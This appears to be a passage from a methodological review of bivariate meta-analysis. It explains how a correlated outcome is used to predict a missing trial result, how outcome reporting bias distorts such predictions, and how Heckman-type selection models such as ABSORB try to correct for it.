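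Estimating the correlation well takes precise studies as well as many of them. In a scenario where sampling error was much larger than the real differences between studies, 58% of the correlation estimates were −1 or +1 even with 50 complete studies. Large sampling error probably explains the CD4 result too, since the average sampling variance there for the effect on AIDS or death was 0.15, about three times the estimated variance of the true effects.

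Riley and colleagues recommend a binomial model for proportions such as sensitivity, because the normal model can give biased estimates when studies are small or proportions are near 0 or 1. But the binomial model works less well with extreme correlations. In simulations with ten studies, it failed to converge properly in 397 of 1,000 attempts. On the telomerase data, the standard error of the pooled sensitivity on the log-odds scale was 30.5 with one set of starting values and close to zero with another.

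### Pooled averages and single predictions

An extreme estimate of the correlation does little harm to a pooled average. Riley and colleagues found almost no bias in the averages in any of their normal-model simulations. The main side effect was that the model overestimated the spread of the true effects, because when the correlation cannot go beyond 1, the model can match a large covariance only by increasing the two standard deviations. With five studies and a true correlation of 0.8, the estimated variances were about 10% too high on average, which made the standard errors of the averages slightly too large.

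Individual meta-analyses can still change noticeably. For the CD4 data, switching from a separate analysis of AIDS or death to the bivariate model nearly doubled the estimated variance of the effects on that outcome, from 0.025 to 0.048, and moved the pooled hazard ratio from 0.95 to 0.90.

The averages are unbiased because errors in the slope tend to cancel out. A slope that is too steep raises the estimate when the incomplete studies happen to have high first results and lowers it when they have low ones. If the gaps are random, both are equally likely. The error doesn't cancel in a prediction for one trial, because that trial's first result is a known distance from the average, and the error in the slope is multiplied by that distance.

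In the worked example, the correct prediction is −0.244 with a standard deviation of 0.105. An estimated correlation of +1 would change this to −0.280 with a standard deviation of 0.067. That prediction is still reasonable, but its 95% interval would contain the true effect only about 76% of the time. An estimate of −1 would change the prediction to +0.08, also with a standard deviation of 0.067, which means predicting harm from a treatment that probably works. The 95% interval would then contain the true effect only about 3% of the time.

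The standard deviation is too small because a correlation of ±1 removes the scatter of true effects around the line. The variance of the prediction becomes

$$\tau_2^2\,\frac{s_1^2}{\tau_1^2+s_1^2}$$

which goes to zero as the first result gets more precise. For a very large trial, the model would claim to know the missing effect almost exactly. The overestimated spread does not make up for this: raising both variances in the example by 10% increases the standard deviation only from 0.067 to 0.068.

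Anyone judging a published prediction should therefore look for the estimated correlation, its interval, and the number of studies that reported both outcomes. If the correlation is estimated at ±1, the interval around the prediction is probably too narrow unless the analysis allows for other values.

### Prior distributions

A Bayesian analysis allows for other values of the correlation. The analyst specifies a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and the model averages its predictions over the values that remain plausible afterwards.

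With few complete studies, the prior on the correlation strongly influences the prediction. Suppose there are no complete studies, but the other numbers in the worked example are known. If every correlation from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the prediction is −0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.139. If every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally plausible, the prediction is −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.165. This standard deviation is larger than the 0.15 from ignoring the first outcome, because an unusually strong first result could now mean either a strong second effect or a harmful one. Restricting the correlation to positive values reduces the uncertainty a lot, but the analyst needs a medical reason for doing so.

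A better prior uses outside data. *Multivariate meta-analysis of mixed outcomes* does this for two measures of rheumatoid arthritis, a disability questionnaire and a disease activity score. Its prior for the within-study correlation came from individual patient data and had a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.35. The prior for the between-study correlation came from the published results of other studies and had a much wider interval, from 0.46 to 0.999. Eight patient groups had questionnaire results. The joint analysis added ten groups that had only the activity score, and the interval for the average change in disability became 25% narrower.

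Priors for the spread of the true effects matter too. Bujkiewicz and colleagues tried a common choice, the inverse Wishart distribution, as a single prior for the two standard deviations and the correlation. They set it up so that all correlations were equally likely beforehand, but this also imposed fairly strong assumptions about the standard deviations. One version gave greatly inflated intervals, while another gave intervals close to those of their preferred model, which has separate priors for each standard deviation and for the correlation. The preferred model gave very similar results with four different priors for the standard deviations.

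That reassurance comes from data sets with a fair number of trials. *A Comparison of the Performance of 6 Surrogacy Models* reports that the bivariate model gave the most robust results on both of its data sets, but on the smaller one the model needed informative priors for the spread of the effects. The docetaxel analysis was also Bayesian, and its prediction probably depended a good deal on the priors because it had only three complete trials.

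### Measuring how much an average gains

Copas, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *The role of secondary outcomes in multivariate meta-analysis*, measure the benefit of a second outcome by comparing two variances. Here the average of interest is $\beta_2$, and the efficiency is

$$E = \frac{\text{variance of the estimate of } \beta_2 \text{ using both outcomes}}{\text{variance of the estimate of } \beta_2 \text{ using the second outcome alone}}$$

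The borrowing of strength is $1 - E$, the share of the variance that the correlated outcome removes. Copas and colleagues also express the gain as a number of extra studies, $n(1-E)/E$. With nine studies and $E = 0.9$, this is 9 × 0.1/0.9 = 1, so the correlated outcome adds as much precision as one more study would.

A high correlation does not guarantee any gain. If every study reports both outcomes and all the studies have the same variance matrix, the borrowing of strength is exactly zero. To see why, suppose $n$ equally precise studies report the first outcome but only some of them report the second. The bivariate estimate of the second average is then

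$$\hat\beta_2 = \bar Y_{2} + b\,(\bar Y_{1,\text{all}} - \bar Y_{1,\text{complete}})$$

Here $\bar Y_2$ is the average of the published second results, and $b$ is the slope for predicting a second result from a first. The bracket is the difference between the average first result in all the studies and the average in the complete ones. If the complete studies had unusually good first results, they probably had unusually good second results too, and the formula corrects for this. When every study is complete, the two averages are equal and the correction is zero.

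In this simple case, the borrowing of strength equals $r^2$ times the share of studies without the second outcome, where $r$ is the correlation between the two published estimates across studies. If $r = 0.8$ and half the second results are missing, it is 0.64 × 0.5 = 32%. This agrees well with one of Riley and colleagues' simulations, which had 50 studies, half of them incomplete, and little sampling error. Using both outcomes in that simulation reduced the average standard error from 0.099 to 0.082, a 31% reduction in variance.

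When every study reports all the outcomes, a joint analysis can still borrow some information across outcomes if the studies' variance matrices differ, but usually not much. In the 49 critical-care meta-analyses that Moran examined, joint analysis made some mortality estimates more precise and others less precise, and it tended to make the estimates for the second outcome less precise.

Hattle, Burke and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of multiple outcomes*, measured borrowing of strength in 43 Cochrane reviews. Each review had two yes-or-no outcomes that were either nested or mutually exclusive, so the researchers could calculate the within-study correlations from the event counts. They analysed the outcomes separately and then together, and calculated the borrowing of strength for each of the 86 outcomes. The median was 9.0%, about the same as in the nine-study example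 above. A quarter of the values were below 2.7%, but 22 were above 20%, and the largest was 57.2%.

Borrowing was about half a percentage point greater for each additional percentage point of studies missing the outcome. However, the survey included only reviews in which at least seven studies reported both outcomes, or at least half did if the review had more than 14 studies. It therefore left out reviews with very few studies reporting both, where a second outcome could in principle add more but the correlation is hardest to estimate.

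Hattle and colleagues concentrated on models without random effects, partly because the random-effects versions often gave correlations of −1 or +1. That choice may matter for the review with the most borrowing, where the pooled log odds ratio was −1.22 (95% confidence interval −1.33 to −1.11) from the outcome alone and −0.81 (−0.88 to −0.73) from the joint analysis. The intervals do not overlap, even though both analyses use the same data on that outcome. A shift this large suggests that the studies without the outcome differed from the others, or that a single common effect was a poor assumption.

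These figures don't measure how well the model predicts one missing result. If all the past trials are complete and equally precise, using the correlation doesn't improve the estimates of the averages, but such data are the best for learning to predict the next trial. In the worked example, knowing the first result reduces the variance of the true second effect by 51%, no matter how little it improves the estimate of the average.

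### Hiding a published result and predicting it

An analyst can test single predictions by taking a trial that reported both outcomes, deleting the second result and fitting the model to everything else. The model predicts the deleted result from the trial's first result. After repeating this for every such trial, the analyst checks how far the predictions were from the published results and how often the 95% intervals contained those results. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 20* (Bujkiewicz, Achana and colleagues, 2019), a guide to evaluating surrogate endpoints for NICE appraisals, includes this procedure.

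In their 2015 article, Bujkiewicz and colleagues tested their predictions of disability from relapses in multiple sclerosis this way. For 24 of the 25 trials, the intervals from all the models contained the published result. In the exception, a trial by Durelli, the treatment reduced disability progression far more than it reduced relapses. Only a bivariate model with one of the Wishart priors had an interval wide enough to include that trial's result.

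Because of this failure, Bujkiewicz and colleagues did not conclude that relapse rate was a good surrogate for disability. That seems a little strict, since 95% intervals should miss about one result in 20. The successes are not very strong evidence either. Millefiorini's trial had an even more unusual pair of results than Durelli's, but it was small, and its published result was so imprecise that the 95% interval still contained it.

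The test also distinguishes poorly between good and bad models. In these data, the bivariate intervals for the true effect were almost three times as wide as those from fixed-effect meta-regression, yet both models passed for the same 24 trials. This can happen because every model's interval for a published result must also allow for that result's sampling error. Suppose the correct standard deviation for a true effect is 0.105 and an overconfident model gives 0.067, making its interval 36% too narrow. If the published estimate has a standard error of 0.12 and no within-study correlation, the model's interval for that estimate is only 14% too narrow. Even if its predictions were centred correctly, the overconfident model would miss about 9% of published results instead of 5%, or about two in 25 trials instead of one.

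Much of the extra width disappeared when Bujkiewicz and colleagues fitted non-Bayesian versions of the models, which treat the estimated parameters as exact. The bivariate intervals were then only 1.69 times as wide as those from fixed-effect meta-regression.

Their gastric cancer data came from trials comparing chemotherapy after surgery with surgery alone. They predicted the effect on overall survival from the effect on disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns, a new cancer appears or the patient dies. They hid each of the older trials in turn, and also used those trials to predict the results of a separate set. Like the group that had assembled the data, they concluded that disease-free survival was a good surrogate.

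For one trial, B-CLASSIC, both Bayesian meta-regressions predicted a statistically significant survival benefit, although the published benefit was only borderline significant. The models that allow for sampling error in the first outcome did not. But the bivariate models had the largest errors in their point predictions. Bujkiewicz and colleagues suspected that these models pull unusual trials too strongly towards the average.

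Simulation allows a more direct test because the researcher can check the intervals against known true effects. Bujkiewicz and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of trials from a bivariate model whose parameters, taken from the multiple sclerosis data, imply a between-study correlation of about 0.75. The intervals from fixed-effect meta-regression missed the true effect most often. The bivariate model with a Wishart prior gave intervals that were somewhat too wide, and the version Bujkiewicz and colleagues preferred was less reliable for new trials unlike the old ones.

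Predicting a published result that has been hidden is slightly easier than predicting an unpublished one. Bujkiewicz and colleagues took the standard error of each hidden result from the trial report, whereas someone predicting a real missing result usually has to estimate it. A larger difference is that every trial in the test had published its second result. If trialists withhold results because the results are poor, a model can pass the test and still give predictions that are too optimistic for unpublished results.

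## What borrowing does when unfavourable results are withheld

Before using the formula to predict a missing result, an analyst should find out why it is missing. If a trial never measured quality of life, the prediction may be reasonable. If the researchers measured it and left out a poor result, the prediction will probably be too high, and more so when the two outcomes are weakly correlated.

### Finding out why a result is missing

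In their 2018 guide, Kirkham and colleagues advise reviewers to look first for the unreported result, by searching trial registries, regulators' databases, conference abstracts and court documents, and by writing to the trialists. They also warn against excluding a trial because it does not report the outcome of interest, which a quarter of Cochrane reviews were still doing. The topiramate review, for example, had excluded a twelfth trial for this reason.

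If the search fails, reviewers can grade the gap on the nine-point scale from the 2010 survey of Cochrane reviews. It comes from a research programme called ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials). For outcomes that measure benefit, the grades are:

| Grade | What reviewers conclude from the trial report | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | Analysed, but the report says only that the result was not significant | High |
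| B | Analysed, but the report says only that the result was significant | None |
| C | Analysed, but with too few figures for a meta-analysis | Low |
| D | Analysed, with no result given | High |
| E | Measured, and probably analysed but left out because it was not significant | High |
| F | Measured, but probably not analysed | Low |
| G | Not mentioned, but probably measured, analysed and left out because it was not significant | High |
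| H | Not mentioned, and probably not measured | Low |
| I | Clearly not measured | None |

Risk here means the risk that the meta-analysis lacks a non-significant result, so grade B carries none, even though the figure is missing. Grades E and G depend on clinical judgement about what trialists in the field usually measure and analyse, so the guide recommends that at least two people grade each gap independently. Two methodologists and a neurologist did this for the topiramate review. Sometimes another outcome can rule out some grades. The two seizure outcomes in that review come from the same counts, so grades H and I cannot apply to a trial that reported one of them.

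Harms have a separate scale because trialists may want to hide a significant result. A report gets a high-risk grade if it says only that a harm differed significantly between the groups, or if it gives a single total for all patients, which could conceal an excess in the treated group.

The formula is easiest to defend for grades F, H and I. Saracini and Held (2024) point out in *Addressing Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* that the most established correction for outcome reporting bias treats low-risk unreported results as missing at random. For the high-risk grades A, D, E and G, the prediction is likely to be too favourable. But a high-risk grade is weak evidence about any one trial, since trialists' replies did not confirm most of the suspicions that the 2010 survey could check.

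Missing results with a high risk of reporting bias can still change a review's conclusions. In a sensitivity analysis of 81 meta-analyses from the same survey, Kirkham and colleagues found that adjusting for outcome reporting bias reduced the estimated effect by at least 20% in 19 of them. Eight of the 42 meta-analyses that had been statistically significant lost significance after the adjustment.

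### When the formula still holds

Let $y_1$ be a trial's reported first result and $y_2$ its second. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the second result in trials that withheld it:

$$f(y_2\mid y_1,\text{withheld}) = f(y_2\mid y_1)\times\frac{P(\text{withheld}\mid y_1,y_2)}{P(\text{withheld}\mid y_1)}$$

The formula for a missing result uses $f(y_2\mid y_1)$, the distribution of the second result across all trials with the same first result. If the decision to withhold depends only on $y_1$, the results are missing at random, the fraction equals 1 and the formula is correct. For example, trialists might leave out the quality-of-life result whenever the readmission result is disappointing, without looking at the quality-of-life data.

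The decision to report a result can also depend on other recorded features of a trial, such as its size. Alfarone and Gondan (2026), in *Change of d-irection*, simulated meta-analyses of 50 psychotherapy trials with two measures of the same illness, a clinician's rating and the patient's own. The bivariate model still gave unbiased averages when smaller trials were more likely to lack the clinician's rating.

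Even this harmless kind of selection can distort a correlation calculated from the complete trials alone. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and trialists report the second outcome only when the first is above average. The correlation in the complete trials falls to 0.63 because they cover a narrower range of first results, but the slope for predicting the second result from the first does not change. A bivariate model can recover the true correlation by also using the first results from the incomplete trials.

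### When the decision depends on the missing value

If trialists look at the second result before deciding whether to report it, the fraction in Bayes' rule no longer equals 1. The error is easiest to calculate in standard units, where each result has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across trials. Higher values are better, and $r$ is the correlation between the two results. Among trials with the same first result $y_1$, the second results are normally distributed with mean $m = r y_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{1-r^2}$.

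Suppose trialists withhold every second result below some threshold $k$. The withheld results then follow a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with everything above $k$ removed. To find its mean, let $a = (k-m)/\sigma$ be the distance from the prediction to the threshold, measured in standard deviations. Write $\phi(a)$ for the height of the standard normal curve at $a$ and $\Phi(a)$ for the area to its left. The slope of the curve at any point $z$ is $-z\phi(z)$, so

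$$\int_{-\infty}^{a} z\,\phi(z)\,dz = -\phi(a)$$

Dividing by the area $\Phi(a)$ gives the mean of a standard normal variable below $a$. Converting back to the original scale gives

$$E(Y_2\mid y_1,\ Y_2<k) = m - \sigma\,\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)}$$

Now suppose trialists withhold the second result whenever it falls below its own prediction, so that $k = m$ and $a = 0$. The ratio is then 0.399/0.5, or about 0.798. With a correlation of 0.8 and a first result of +1, the prediction is 0.80 and $\sigma$ is 0.6. The withheld results average 0.80 − 0.798 × 0.6 = 0.32. Other correlations give:

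| Correlation | Standard deviation around the prediction | Prediction | Average withheld result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 | −0.46 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Withholding unfavourable results can bias predictions more when the correlation is weak, because second results vary more around the prediction and the hidden ones can be much worse than predicted. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula predicts a result somewhat above average, while the typical withheld result is well below average.

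Trialists do not calculate such predictions, but they may hide a result that is disappointing compared with how well the first outcome turned out. They might instead use a fixed threshold, such as withholding any second result below the average of 0. With a correlation of 0.8, 9% of trials with a first result of +1 would then withhold the second, and the withheld results would average −0.28. With a correlation of 0.3, 38% would withhold it, and the average would be −0.66. The predictions of 0.8 and 0.3 would therefore be too high by an average of 1.08 and 0.96, so in this example a stronger correlation makes withholding rarer but does not improve the prediction for a withheld result.

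The truncated normal distribution can also improve a prediction when the trial report gives a clue about the missing result. In the worked example with log hazard ratios, the predicted estimate for the second outcome was −0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.137, and the standard error of the estimate itself was 0.12. If the report says only that this result was not significant (grade A), the estimate must lie within 1.96 × 0.12 = 0.235 of zero. Restricting the predicted distribution to that range changes the prediction to −0.14, or from a hazard ratio of 0.76 to one of 0.87. For grades E and G, the calculation is only as reliable as the reviewers' guess that the result was not significant.

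### Errors in the fitted relation

These calculations assume that the analyst knows the true averages and correlation. In practice the analyst must estimate them, and if trialists have withheld poor second results, the estimates will be wrong however many trials there are. The next table compares the two withholding rules in a very large set of trials that all report the first outcome. The predictions are for a trial with a first result of +1 and come from a straight line fitted to the complete trials.

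| Second results withheld | True correlation | Correlation in complete trials | Prediction | Average withheld result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those below their own prediction | 0.8 | 0.91 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Those below their own prediction | 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.06 | −0.46 |
| Those below average | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Those below average | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.89 | −0.66 |

Withholding results below their own prediction removes the lower half of the scatter around the line, so the outcomes seem more closely related than they are. Withholding results below average mainly narrows the range of second results, which weakens the correlation. An analyst who suspects selection therefore can't tell whether the correlation is too high or too low without knowing how the trialists decided what to withhold, but the predictions are too high in every row.

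Withholding unfavourable results also distorts the intervals. In the first row, the 95% interval based on the true averages and correlation runs from −0.38 to 1.98 and contains 95% of the withheld results, all in its lower half. The interval from the fitted line runs from 0.57 to 1.99 and contains only 30% of the withheld results. But it contains 95% of the published second results from trials with the same first result, so the model would pass a test in which published results are hidden and then predicted.

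Chance adds to the problem when there are few trials. For the topiramate data, Burgwinkel and colleagues used the correlation between the published effects on the two seizure outcomes as a substitute for the unknown within-study correlation. Their estimate was −0.33 (95% confidence interval −0.90 to 0.66), but the true within-study correlation must be positive, because a patient with no seizures also counts as having had them halved. Only six trials had reported both outcomes, and in two of them no patient in either group had become free of seizures.

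Saracini and Held warn that a joint model may also bias the estimate for an outcome that every trial reports, because that estimate borrows from the inflated results for the other outcome.

### Why pooled averages can still improve

Simulations nevertheless show that borrowing can help when results are missing because they were unfavourable. In *A multivariate meta-analysis approach for reducing the impact of outcome reporting bias*, Kirkham, Riley and Williamson (2012) simulated meta-analyses of two correlated outcomes in which trialists withheld results selectively. They used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all trials share the same true effects. Analysing the two outcomes jointly gave less biased pooled effects than analysing each separately. They also applied the method to a Cochrane review and extended it to random effects. An earlier conference abstract by the same researchers,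 *Is multivariate meta-analysis a solution for reducing the impact of outcome reporting bias?*, reports that the confidence intervals also contained the true effect more reliably, and that the improvements grew with the correlation.

In the example with a fixed threshold, trialists withhold the second result whenever it is below the true average of 0, so the published second results average 0.80. With a correlation of 0.8, trials that publish their second result tend to have better first results than the incomplete trials. The bivariate model uses this difference to lower its estimate of the second average to 0.48. With a correlation of 0.3, the estimate falls only to 0.77.

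*Change of d-irection* gives a similar result for random effects. Alfarone and Gondan found that when unfavourable effects were more likely to be missing, the bivariate model overestimated both averages, but by less than separate analyses did. About 40% of the results for each outcome were missing.

The remaining bias can be large. Burgwinkel and colleagues simulated trials that always reported one outcome and selectively reported the other, then fitted an ordinary bivariate random-effects model. When the true effects varied greatly between trials and trialists chose what to report by statistical significance, the bias was around 0.2, for a true average effect of 0.4. With this much variation, adding more trials made the confidence intervals less reliable, presumably because they became narrower around the wrong value. The correlations were never above 0.4, so the model could not borrow much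 strength. But Burgwinkel and colleagues gave the model the true between-study variances and correlation, which prevented some of the errors in the fitted relation.

Frosi, Riley and colleagues (2015), in *Multivariate meta-analysis helps examine the impact of outcome reporting bias*, used real data from 21 Cochrane reviews of rheumatoid arthritis treatments. They assessed eight outcomes on the nine-point scale. All 21 reviews lacked data on at least one of the eight, and of 1,118 outcomes in 155 trials, 247 (22%) were highly suspect. Analysing the outcomes jointly rather than separately sometimes changed the estimates importantly, by as much as 176%.

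The arthritis reviews are better evidence that the choice of method matters than that borrowing removed the bias. A difference between two estimates does not show which is closer to the truth, and even a small change can be a huge percentage when the original estimate is near zero. *Multivariate Meta-Analysis Methods for Bias Reduction in Systematic Reviews* (Frosi, 2017) added simulations with data on individual participants. Joint analysis again tended to reduce bias, but Frosi found benefits in only some of the arthritis reviews and concluded that the method does not solve every problem of missing data.

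Bai and colleagues object that joint modelling assumes results are missing at random. They cite the 2012 and 2015 studies but say it is unclear whether joint modelling alone reduces the bias at all. The simulations show that it can, though Copas and colleagues read the 2012 study as showing this only "in some circumstances". Borrowing can correct for selection only to the extent that the selection shows in the first results. If trialists withhold second results that fall below their own prediction, the complete and incomplete trials have the same first results on average, so the bivariate model makes no correction. With a correlation of 0.8, the estimated average is 0.48 with or without borrowing.

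Borrowing can even make the estimate of the average worse. Suppose the true average is still 0, the correlation is 0.8, and trialists report a second outcome only when the first was below average and the second was better than predicted from the first, perhaps to have something positive to publish. The published second results then average −0.16, because the two kinds of selection partly cancel out. The bivariate model corrects for the poor first results but not for the selection of better-than-predicted second results, so its estimate is 0.48.

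The simulations and the objection are compatible, because borrowing can make the average less biased and still predict the withheld results very poorly. When trialists withhold the second result whenever it is below average and the correlation is 0.8, borrowing reduces the bias in the average from 0.80 to 0.48. Half the second results are missing, so the average error in predicting them is twice that bias, and it falls from 1.60 to 0.97 standard deviations.

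Borrowing from a good first result can make the prediction worse. When the first result is +1, the withheld second results average −0.28. An analyst who ignored the first result would guess 0.80, the average of the published results. The bivariate model predicts 0.98, which is further off, because the good first result raises its prediction even though the second result was withheld only because it was poor.

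## Correcting for selection, and why the correction is fragile

A selection model is meant to correct these errors by jointly describing the result and the decision to report it. Economists developed the idea for data such as wages, which a survey can record only for people who have jobs. James Heckman published the standard version in 1979, and statisticians later adapted it to unpublished trials and then to unreported outcomes.

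### One equation for the result, one for the decision

Consider trials that all have the same first result. In the standard units used earlier, where higher is better, the model for the second result is

$$y_2 = m + \sigma e, \qquad z = g + d$$

In the first equation, the second result equals its prediction $m$ plus scatter. In the second equation, $z$ is the trialists' inclination to report that result, and they report it whenever $z$ is above zero. Nobody observes $z$, only whether the result was reported. The term $g$ contains the known influences on reporting, such as the size of the trial, and $d$ contains everything else. Both $e$ and $d$ have a standard normal distribution, so the probability of reporting is $\Phi(g)$.

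The errors $e$ and $d$ have a correlation $\kappa$, which measures how strongly the result itself affects the decision to report it. If $\kappa$ is zero, the results are missing at random. If $\kappa$ is positive, trials whose second result beat the prediction are more likely to report it.

A trial reports when $d$ is above $-g$. By the same truncated-normal calculation as before, $d$ then averages $\phi(g)/\Phi(g)$, and $e$ averages $\kappa$ times as much. Hence

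$$E(y_2 \mid \text{reported}) = m + \kappa\sigma\,\frac{\phi(g)}{\Phi(g)}$$

$$E(y_2 \mid \text{withheld}) = m - \kappa\sigma\,\frac{\phi(g)}{1-\Phi(g)}$$

The ratio $\phi(g)/\Phi(g)$ is Heckman's correction term, also called the inverse Mills ratio. It is large for a trial that was unlikely to report, because such a trial probably needed an unusually good result to do so. It is close to zero for a trial that was almost certain to report.

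With a correlation of 0.8 between the outcomes and a first result of +1, the prediction $m$ is 0.80 and $\sigma$ is 0.6. If $\kappa$ is 0.9, the averages are:

| Probability of reporting | Average published result | Average withheld result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | −0.15 |
| 50% | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.69 |

A missing result is therefore a worse sign when reporting is the norm. If only one trial in ten reports the outcome, the withheld results are nearly as good as predicted, and the published ones are misleadingly good.

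Heckman's two-step method first uses all the trials to estimate each one's probability of reporting. It then fits a regression to the published results, with the correction term as an extra predictor. The coefficient on that term estimates $\kappa\sigma$, and the rest of the regression estimates $m$. The maximum-likelihood version fits both equations at once.

### What an instrument adds

The second step works well only if something changes the probability of reporting without changing the result. Economists call such a variable an instrument, and they call the requirement that it not affect the result the exclusion restriction. Suppose one journal's rules lead 90% of trials to report the second outcome, another's lead 10% to report it, and trialists choose between the journals for reasons unrelated to their results. In the example, the published results average 0.91 in the first journal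 and 1.75 in the second. The true averages are the same, so selection accounts for the whole difference of 0.84. The correction term is 0.195 in the first journal and 1.755 in the second, a difference of 1.56. Dividing 0.84 by 1.56 gives $\kappa\sigma = 0.54$, and subtracting 0.54 × 0.195 from 0.91 recovers the correct prediction of 0.80. A law that requires some AI developers but not others to publish a test could also be an instrument.

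Without an instrument, the probability of reporting may depend only on the first result, which is already in the regression. As $g$ rises from −1 to 1, the probability of reporting rises from 16% to 84% and the correction term falls from 1.53 to 0.29, staying within about 0.11 of a straight line. This makes the term hard to distinguish from an ordinary effect of the first result. Only its slight curve separates the two, and in the example that curve amounts to about 0.06, against a scatter of 0.6. Using the curve to separate them also requires assuming that the errors are normal, and a curve in the true relation between the outcomes would look the same.

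Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much this matters. He generated data from a known curve with normal noise, then used a selection rule to hide half of the points. The rule favoured points with high noise and rarely selected points at one end of the curve. He fitted groups of five neural networks to the selected points and checked how often their 90% intervals contained new values from the rarely selected region. With a correlation of 0.9 between the noise and the selection error, the results were:

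| Method | Coverage with an instrument | Coverage without |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Two-step correction | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Maximum-likelihood correction | 89.1% | 84.7% |

With the instrument, the two-step correction removed almost all the bias, leaving an average error of 0.002, compared with 0.441 for the uncorrected networks. Without it, the two-step predictions were off by 0.778, more than the standard deviation of the noise (0.5). Part of the drop in coverage occurred because removing the instrument made the problem harder, not because information was lost. The instrument in Howe's data is random, so without it noise has a larger effect on which points appear, and the uncorrected networks also did much worse.

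The good coverage in the last row of the table is misleading. Without an instrument, the maximum-likelihood predictions were still off by 0.582, and the estimated correlation was 0.14 instead of 0.9. The data contained so little information about the selection that the five networks gave different results, and these differences widened the intervals until they usually included the true value. A reader who saw good coverage and a correlation near zero would conclude that there was little selection to worry about.

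Howe also tried a popular alternative, which weights each selected point by one divided by its probability of selection. Even with the true probabilities and the instrument present, coverage was only 43.1%, worse than with no correction. Weighting compensates for having too few points from the rarely selected region, but it doesn't correct for those points having favorable results by chance, and it gives them more influence.

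The maximum-likelihood version had another weakness, which was that its neural networks could bend the curve to fit the selected points and leave nothing for the correction term to explain. In one test run, the estimated correlation fell to 0.16, although the true value was 0.8. Howe prevented this by holding the correlation at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 rounds of training, but he recommends the two-step version as the default.

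His last analysis used real benchmark scores from Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers until 2025. For each task, such as machine translation, he took the eight datasets on which papers most often reported results. He predicted each score from the same method's scores on other datasets, and used the same variables to predict whether the paper reported the score, so he had no instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation between the errors was −1 or +1, which would mean that chance variation in the score completely determined the unexplained part of the decision to report.

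The other fits disagree on the direction of selection. For ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of a well-known image test, the correlation was 0.87, as if researchers reported better-than-expected scores. For machine translation it was −0.90, as if they preferred to report worse-than-expected ones, which is hard to believe. Howe presents these figures as a warning and suggests page limits and the release dates of datasets as possible instruments. Many of the blanks in such tables are also probably tests that nobody ran, so a single reporting equation has to cover both the decision to run a test and the decision to report its result.

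### A selection model for two outcomes

Bai and colleagues built a selection model into bivariate meta-analysis and called it ABSORB. Each outcome $j$ in study $i$ has the usual equation, with an average effect, a random effect and sampling error, plus a hidden reporting variable:

$$z_{ij} = \gamma_{0j} + \gamma_{1j}/s_{ij} + d_{ij}$$

The study reports the outcome if $z_{ij}$ is above zero. The first parameter sets the general level of reporting, and the second lets precise studies (those with a small standard error $s_{ij}$) report more often. This equation comes from the Copas selection model for whole unpublished studies. The software article *copas* traces that model back to Heckman.

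Precision is the instrument, because in the model it affects reporting but not the true effect. Suppose $\gamma_0 = -0.5$, $\gamma_1 = 0.1$ and the correlation between sampling error and reporting error is 0.9. Published results would then be too high by an average of 0.05 in trials with a standard error of 0.1, and by an average of 0.35 in trials with a standard error of 0.4. If small trials publish better results than large ones, ABSORB attributes at least some of the difference to selective reporting.

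But small trials can have better results because they test a better intervention, as the small nurse-led trial that preceded Tele-HF may have done. This makes the exclusion restriction doubtful even in the field for which Bai and colleagues designed the model.

The model makes two other strong assumptions. The first is that the reporting error is correlated only with the sampling error of the same outcome, and not with the random effect. This means trialists respond to the part of a result that is due to chance and ignore the part that is real, although they see only the sum. The second is that the result for one outcome has no direct influence on whether trialists report the other. The model therefore leaves out trialists who drop quality of life because the readmission result was disappointing, or who publish readmission to make up for a poor quality-of-life result.

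ABSORB has 12 unknown parameters: two average effects, two standard deviations for the true effects, four reporting parameters and four correlations. Bai and colleagues fit it with Bayesian methods, partly because maximum likelihood often fails to converge for models like this. They use very wide priors for the averages and standard deviations, and treat every value from −1 to 1 as equally likely for each correlation. The priors on the reporting parameters are narrower and keep most reporting probabilities between 2.5% and 99.7%. In simulations with selective reporting, ABSORB had less bias and better coverage than methods that drop incomplete studies, fill in missing results or ignore the correlation between outcomes.

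They then applied it to 748 Cochrane reviews, each with at least ten studies, five or more of which reported both outcomes. In 157 reviews (21%), at least one outcome gained or lost statistical significance compared with a bivariate model that ignores selection. The correction made little difference for most reviews. Bai and colleagues measured the distance between the corrected and uncorrected distributions of each average on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and about half the reviews scored below 0.10.

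Nobody knows the true effects in these reviews, so the 157 changes are evidence that the choice of model matters, not that ABSORB was right. A change in significance is also a poor measure of bias, because a model with more unknowns usually gives wider intervals. In the heart failure analysis, for example, the uncorrected relative risk of readmission was 0.931 (95% interval 0.862 to 0.993), and ABSORB changed it to 0.955 (0.876 to 1.051). The estimate rose by only 0.024, but the new interval is 29% wider on the log scale, which would have carried the upper limit past 1 even if the estimate had not moved.

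Bai and colleagues obtained six unpublished quality-of-life results from trialists, which allow a rare comparison of a correction with hidden data. Using only published results, ABSORB estimated that the interventions improved quality of life by 0.150 standard deviations (95% interval 0.009 to 0.278). With the six results added, it estimated 0.138 (0.031 to 0.232). The uncorrected model gave a higher estimate both times, and the gap between the two models narrowed when the hidden results were added. This should happen if the correction was roughly right, but the first interval was so wide that six unremarkable results could hardly have contradicted it. The six results also don't test the correction for readmission, which is the one that changed the clinical conclusion, and adding them barely changed either readmission estimate.

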